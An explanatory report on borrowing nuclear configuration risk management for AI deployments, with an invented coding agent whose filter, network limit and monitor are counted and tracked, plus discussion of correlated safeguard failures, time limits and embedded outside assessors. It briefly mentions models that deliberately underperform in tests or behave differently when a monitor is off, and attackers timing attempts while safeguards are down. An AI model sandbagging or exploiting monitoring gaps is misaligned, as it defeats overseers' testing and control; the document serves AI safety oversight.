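This lets developers update the estimate as soon as they have tested a new model, by entering its score. But the score measures what the model can do in a test, not how people use the deployed product or whether its safeguards are on. If a model solves every exercise in the test, a stronger successor will get the same score. The estimate would stay at $96 million even if the successor raised the real success rate to 12 per cent and the expected loss to $192 million.

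## Which parts of nuclear practice could carry over to AI?

AI companies could adopt the simplest parts of configuration risk management now. They could record which safeguards are working, check that record before each change, and set in advance what action to take when only a given number of safeguards are left. They lack the data to calculate a risk figure like the CDF, and their systems change too fast for a review every few years to be enough. The last column of the table below is an inference from practice in the two fields, not a published finding.

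| Part of nuclear practice | Nearest AI counterpart today | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained model of how accidents happen | Attack scenarios and written safety arguments | Partial: workable for narrow uses, incomplete for general-purpose systems |
| Record of the current configuration | Software settings and logs | Good, if tests confirm that the listed safeguards work |
| Assessment before a change | Safety reviews before a release or a new stage of development | Good, and could extend to smaller changes |
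| Thresholds tied to actions | Capability thresholds in company policies | Good for a count of safeguards, poor for probabilities |
| Hard time limit | Deadlines for reports and incident notices | Good, because stopping a model is usually safe |
| Upkeep of the model | New reports every few months | Needs triggers as well as a schedule |
| Independent check | Outside evaluators under contract | Early, with limited access |

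### An AI deployment has a configuration too

An AI deployment's configuration includes the model's version, its tools, its network access, which safeguards are on, and whether the monitoring works. Any of these except the version can change while the model stays the same.

According to Weglian, configuration risk management can help companies that rely on redundant or diverse protections, especially when maintenance or testing takes some of them out of service. The companies need a way to assess the risk, but if they can't calculate it, they can use a decision tree based on safety functions. He doesn't mention AI, but a company that filters requests, restricts a model's network access and monitors its actions seems to fit the description.

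Some AI researchers have made related points. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed tracking the assumptions behind every figure in a risk model. This would let the people maintaining the model see which assumptions new information had probably overturned. A nuclear plant's change log has a similar purpose.

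Software makes some of this easier than it is at a plant. A shift crew often has to type in that a pump is out of service, but an AI company's computers already record which model version and settings are in use. Mechanics can't run a diesel generator while they overhaul it, whereas engineers can often leave an old filter running until they have tested its replacement. A program can also check every combination of safeguards in advance, since ten safeguards that are each on or off give only 1,024 combinations.

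A reactor has one configuration at any moment, but an AI company has many, because customers and employees use the same model with different tools and safeguards. Each deployment therefore needs its own record.

### A deployment with one safeguard off

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs for its customers. The company has three safeguards to keep people from using the agent to attack other computers. A filter blocks requests and answers that involve attack code. A network limit lets the agent reach only approved sites. A monitor checks the agent's actions and suspends any session that looks like an attack.

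The company requires two working safeguards and uses the same colours as the outage trees at nuclear plants. The status is green when three safeguards are working, yellow when two are, orange when one is and red when none are. Engineers plan to switch the filter off for four hours on Tuesday to update it. Another team has scheduled a one-day trial for Tuesday that removes the network limit by giving the agent open internet access.

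| | Normal | Filter update only | Update and trial together | Trial after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | On | Off | Off | On |
| Network limit | On | On | Off | Off |
| Monitor | On | On | On | On |
| Safeguards, available and required | 3 of 2, green | 2 of 2, yellow | 1 of 2, orange | 2 of 2, yellow |

The table shows the operator that either job is acceptable with precautions, but that the two should not overlap. Each team might have approved its own job without knowing about the other, as can happen with maintenance at a plant. The simplest response is to move the trial to Wednesday. During the update, the company could also forbid changes to the monitor and have someone watch its alerts. If the monitor failed while both jobs were under way, the display would turn red, and the company could switch off the agent's tools at once.

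None of this requires a failure probability, but the company must know that each safeguard it counts is working. Anthropic's filters were missing from some traffic for eleven months, and a table based on the intended settings would have stayed green the whole time. The company could instead test the filter every hour by sending it a request it should block, much as plants test a standby diesel generator by starting it.

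### What a number would require

To calculate the risk of the same deployment, the company would need to know how many serious attempts people make each year and how often each safeguard misses one. It would also need to know how often the same attempt gets past several safeguards, whether people try harder when a safeguard is off, and how much harm a successful attempt does.

Tests can give rough values for some of these. But Jackson and colleagues report that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and less useful for estimating how likely or damaging its use would be. Incident records often leave out which tools or capabilities the AI system contributed.

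Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year, and each of three safeguards misses 5 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, an average of 0.125 attempts a year get past all three (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But if the filter and the monitor share weaknesses, half of the attempts that get past the filter might also get past the monitor, even though the monitor misses 5 per cent of all attempts.

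| Configuration | Colour | Successful attempts a year if misses are independent | If the filter and monitor share weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Filter update only | Yellow | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Update and trial together | Orange | 50 | 50 |
| Trial after the update | Yellow | 2.5 | 25 |

These are yearly rates, so a company would multiply them by the time spent in each configuration, as a plant does for the ICDP. Running the jobs together is the worst choice under both sets of assumptions. But if the safeguards share weaknesses, the two yellow configurations differ tenfold because one relies on the filter and the monitor to back each other up, and counting the safeguards doesn't show this difference.

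The figures also hold only if attackers don't notice the update. If word spread that the filter was off and attempts rose tenfold, the rate during the update would rise from 2.5 to 25. A storm is no more likely to hit a plant when a diesel generator is out of service, but people who want to misuse an AI system can wait until its safeguards are weakest.

The misuse estimate in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* would supply some of these values. It subtracts the risk that existed anyway from the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

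This resembles the incremental CDF, but the baseline is different. Nuclear plant operators subtract the plant's own risk with everything in service, while the safety case uses the risk of a world without the system. That baseline helps with the decision to release the system but doesn't isolate the effect of switching off one filter. To judge Tuesday's update, the coding company would have to subtract the risk of its deployment with all three safeguards on.

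### Why a reactor is easier to model

A nuclear PRA describes a design that stays much the same for years, and analysts can list the accident sequences and draw on decades of failure records. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that fault trees and similar methods are unsuitable for AI because they assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design fault causes the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise.

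A diesel generator that fails to start 5 per cent of the time may well start at the second attempt, but a trick that gets past an AI filter will probably work for anyone who copies it. A filter's 5 per cent miss rate in tests could therefore become much higher quickly. This objection applies more to the calculated figures than to the count of safeguards, though a widely known trick would also make the count misleading.

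Khlaaf's other main objection, which affects both methods, is that general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions and too many possible uses for their risks to be tractably assessed. She proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" used for self-driving vehicles, which describes the conditions in which a system should behave properly. It resembles the statement of scope that a living PRA must have. Narrow deployments seem the best place to try a risk monitor, because a coding agent that can reach only approved sites has fairly clear limits, while a general chatbot has very few.

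Jackson and colleagues also think classical PRA fits AI poorly without significant adaptation, because it assumes analysts can specify most failures in advance. They call the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues a robust way to adapt it, though that judgement isn't independent, since Wisakanto is one of Jackson's co-authors.

The framework's creators acknowledge that modern AI systems are hard to model, comparing the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Their broad bands reflect this uncertainty better than exact probabilities would, but they can hide the effect of a single change. In the invented deployment, if the filter and monitor share weaknesses, switching off the filter doubles the rate from 1.25 to 2.5 a year, but both figures fall in the band from 1 to 10.

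### When the safeguards fail together

Ten safeguards that each failed one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion attempts if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that layers of defence give no extra protection when their failures are perfectly correlated. It concludes that researchers should often favour safety techniques that fail in different ways, even if those techniques fail more often individually.

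A single event can disable safety layers that look separate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows the idea of layered defence from nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a bomb that fell from a plane that was breaking up. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up made two more ineffective.

AI safeguards may be especially prone to shared failures because companies often build them from similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI system writes, another defends and a third tests. If all three have the same blind spots, the first can introduce a flaw that the others miss. The paper also cites research showing that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself.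 Better models might therefore make a company's filter and monitor each stronger but less useful as backups for each other.

Nuclear analysts have the same problem with common-cause failures, but they can use records from many plants to estimate how often a pair of diesel generators fails together. AI developers have no comparable record. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Checking that assumption quickly becomes more work as parameters are added, because a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with 10 parameters has 45.

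A capable model may also behave differently when its circumstances change. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that risk estimates could become less reliable if models routinely "sandbag", meaning they deliberately do worse in tests than they can. Pumps don't pose this problem, because being inspected doesn't change how they perform. If the coding agent could detect that its monitor was off, tests with the monitor on might not show how it would behave then.

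Nuclear plants also don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues explain that regulators require a separate, deterministic analysis, which assumes that a severe accident has begun and is used to check whether the plant can cope. For a large pipe break, the owner must show that the emergency cooling still prevents core damage even with the worst single failure of a safety system. AI developers can rarely offer such a guarantee today because a model's internal workings are determined by training rather than human design. If they copied risk monitors without this analysis, they would leave out much of what makes a reactor safe.

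Touzet and colleagues still see a central role for risk modelling in AI. They describe one possible arrangement, in which regulators require developers to do the modelling and independent experts audit the results, but they leave that choice to policymakers. They say that risk modelling partly explains safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That is plausible, but the nuclear record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from risk monitors. The published support for quantified AI risk models also comes from a fairly small group of people. Papadatos and Murray, for example, co-wrote both this paper and the workshop report.

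### What would count as too much risk?

Even if an AI company could calculate its risk accurately, it would still need a limit to compare that risk with. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that society has not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure the risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision.

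The US nuclear industry proposed the ICDP bands that plants use for maintenance, and the NRC accepted them later. AI companies could similarly propose the first thresholds, but a public body would need the power to reject them.

AI also has no agreed counterpart of core damage, a well-defined event that usually happens before anyone outside the plant is harmed. Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates mostly measure what a model can do, which is an input to a risk model rather than its result. California's SB 53 comes closer to defining an event. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But this threshold doesn't establish how often society would tolerate such an event.

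For day-to-day decisions, a better counterpart might be a serious attempt that gets past every safeguard, whether or not it causes harm. Companies could count these cases, along with near misses in which only one safeguard held, much as the NRC tracks accident precursors. This would give them data well before a catastrophe, but only on the attempts they discovered.

### Time limits without a calculation

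A hard time limit, such as the 30-day backstop in a RICT programme, can be set without a risk figure. The coding company could decide by judgement that the agent loses its tools if the filter isn't back in service within four hours. Software could enforce this limit.

Stopping an AI system is also usually simpler than stopping a reactor. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and has to be cooled, so a forced shutdown carries its own risk. A stopped model has no equivalent hazard, though a hospital or security team that depends on it could be worse off. In many uses, the main cost would be lost business, which gives the company a reason to resist a limit but isn't a safety argument against one.

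The clock should start at the safeguard's last successful test, because the safeguard may have failed long before anyone noticed. If the company tests hourly, it would lose at most one of its four hours, but if it tests weekly, the limit could have passed days before anyone found the failure.

### Reviews that finish too late

Plants with RICT programmes can go three or four years between PRA updates, but AI companies release new models within months and can change a safeguard in days. The workshop's participants did not agree on how often to update AI risk models, but they generally thought that new evidence should trigger updates in addition to any fixed schedule. Such evidence could include a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption. Nuclear plants already combine scheduled updates with ones triggered by new evidence, since they must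 also correct significant errors as soon as practicable.

Outside reviews have to keep up too. METR took slightly more than two months to review Anthropic's February report. A two-month delay would take up about 4 per cent of the life of a PRA that stays in force for four years, but two thirds of the life of an AI risk report that the company replaces after three months.

AI reviewers could save time by borrowing the distinction between PRA maintenance and upgrades. They would examine the company's method thoroughly once, including its scenarios and its rules for counting safeguards, and then check only the changes. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar approach called partial validation, where reviewers test specific components of a risk model when they can't test all of it. For instance, they could measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers and compare the result with the risk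 model's estimate.

This works only while the old scenarios still apply. A much more capable model may be more like a new reactor design than a replacement valve. It would then need a full review, just when the company most wants to release it. Participants also worried that the people who build AI risk models and evaluations have too few resources to keep up.

### An inspector inside the company

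Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with employee-like access, and detailed public reports at least quarterly. The assessors would cover the alignment of the models and two areas that are largely matters of configuration: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the agents' permissions and security controls.

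The nearest nuclear counterpart to an AI assessor is the NRC's resident inspector. Like a resident inspector, the assessor could follow a single change. They could choose a recent safeguard update and check whether the record showed it, whether anyone had assessed it beforehand, and how long the safeguard was off. A four-hour gap in the safeguard would be easy to miss in a quarterly report, so the assessor would need access to the record itself.

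The first such programme at OpenAI is more limited. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and in November the company announced embedded assessors from four outside organisations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessors, that they can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

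These limits matter because staff often know about changes that never reach the formal record, as the NRC found when it visited eight plants. An assessor limited to approved documents and people could find the record consistent and still miss a filter that somebody switched off without recording the change.

AI evaluators also usually work under contract to the companies they assess, while NRC inspectors work for the regulator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, sees these contracts as a possible conflict of interest. In September, California's governor signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether developers of the most powerful systems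 should have to host embedded evaluators.

Jackson and colleagues report a similar point from their workshop, that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge those models with independent information. The paper also suggests research into assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.
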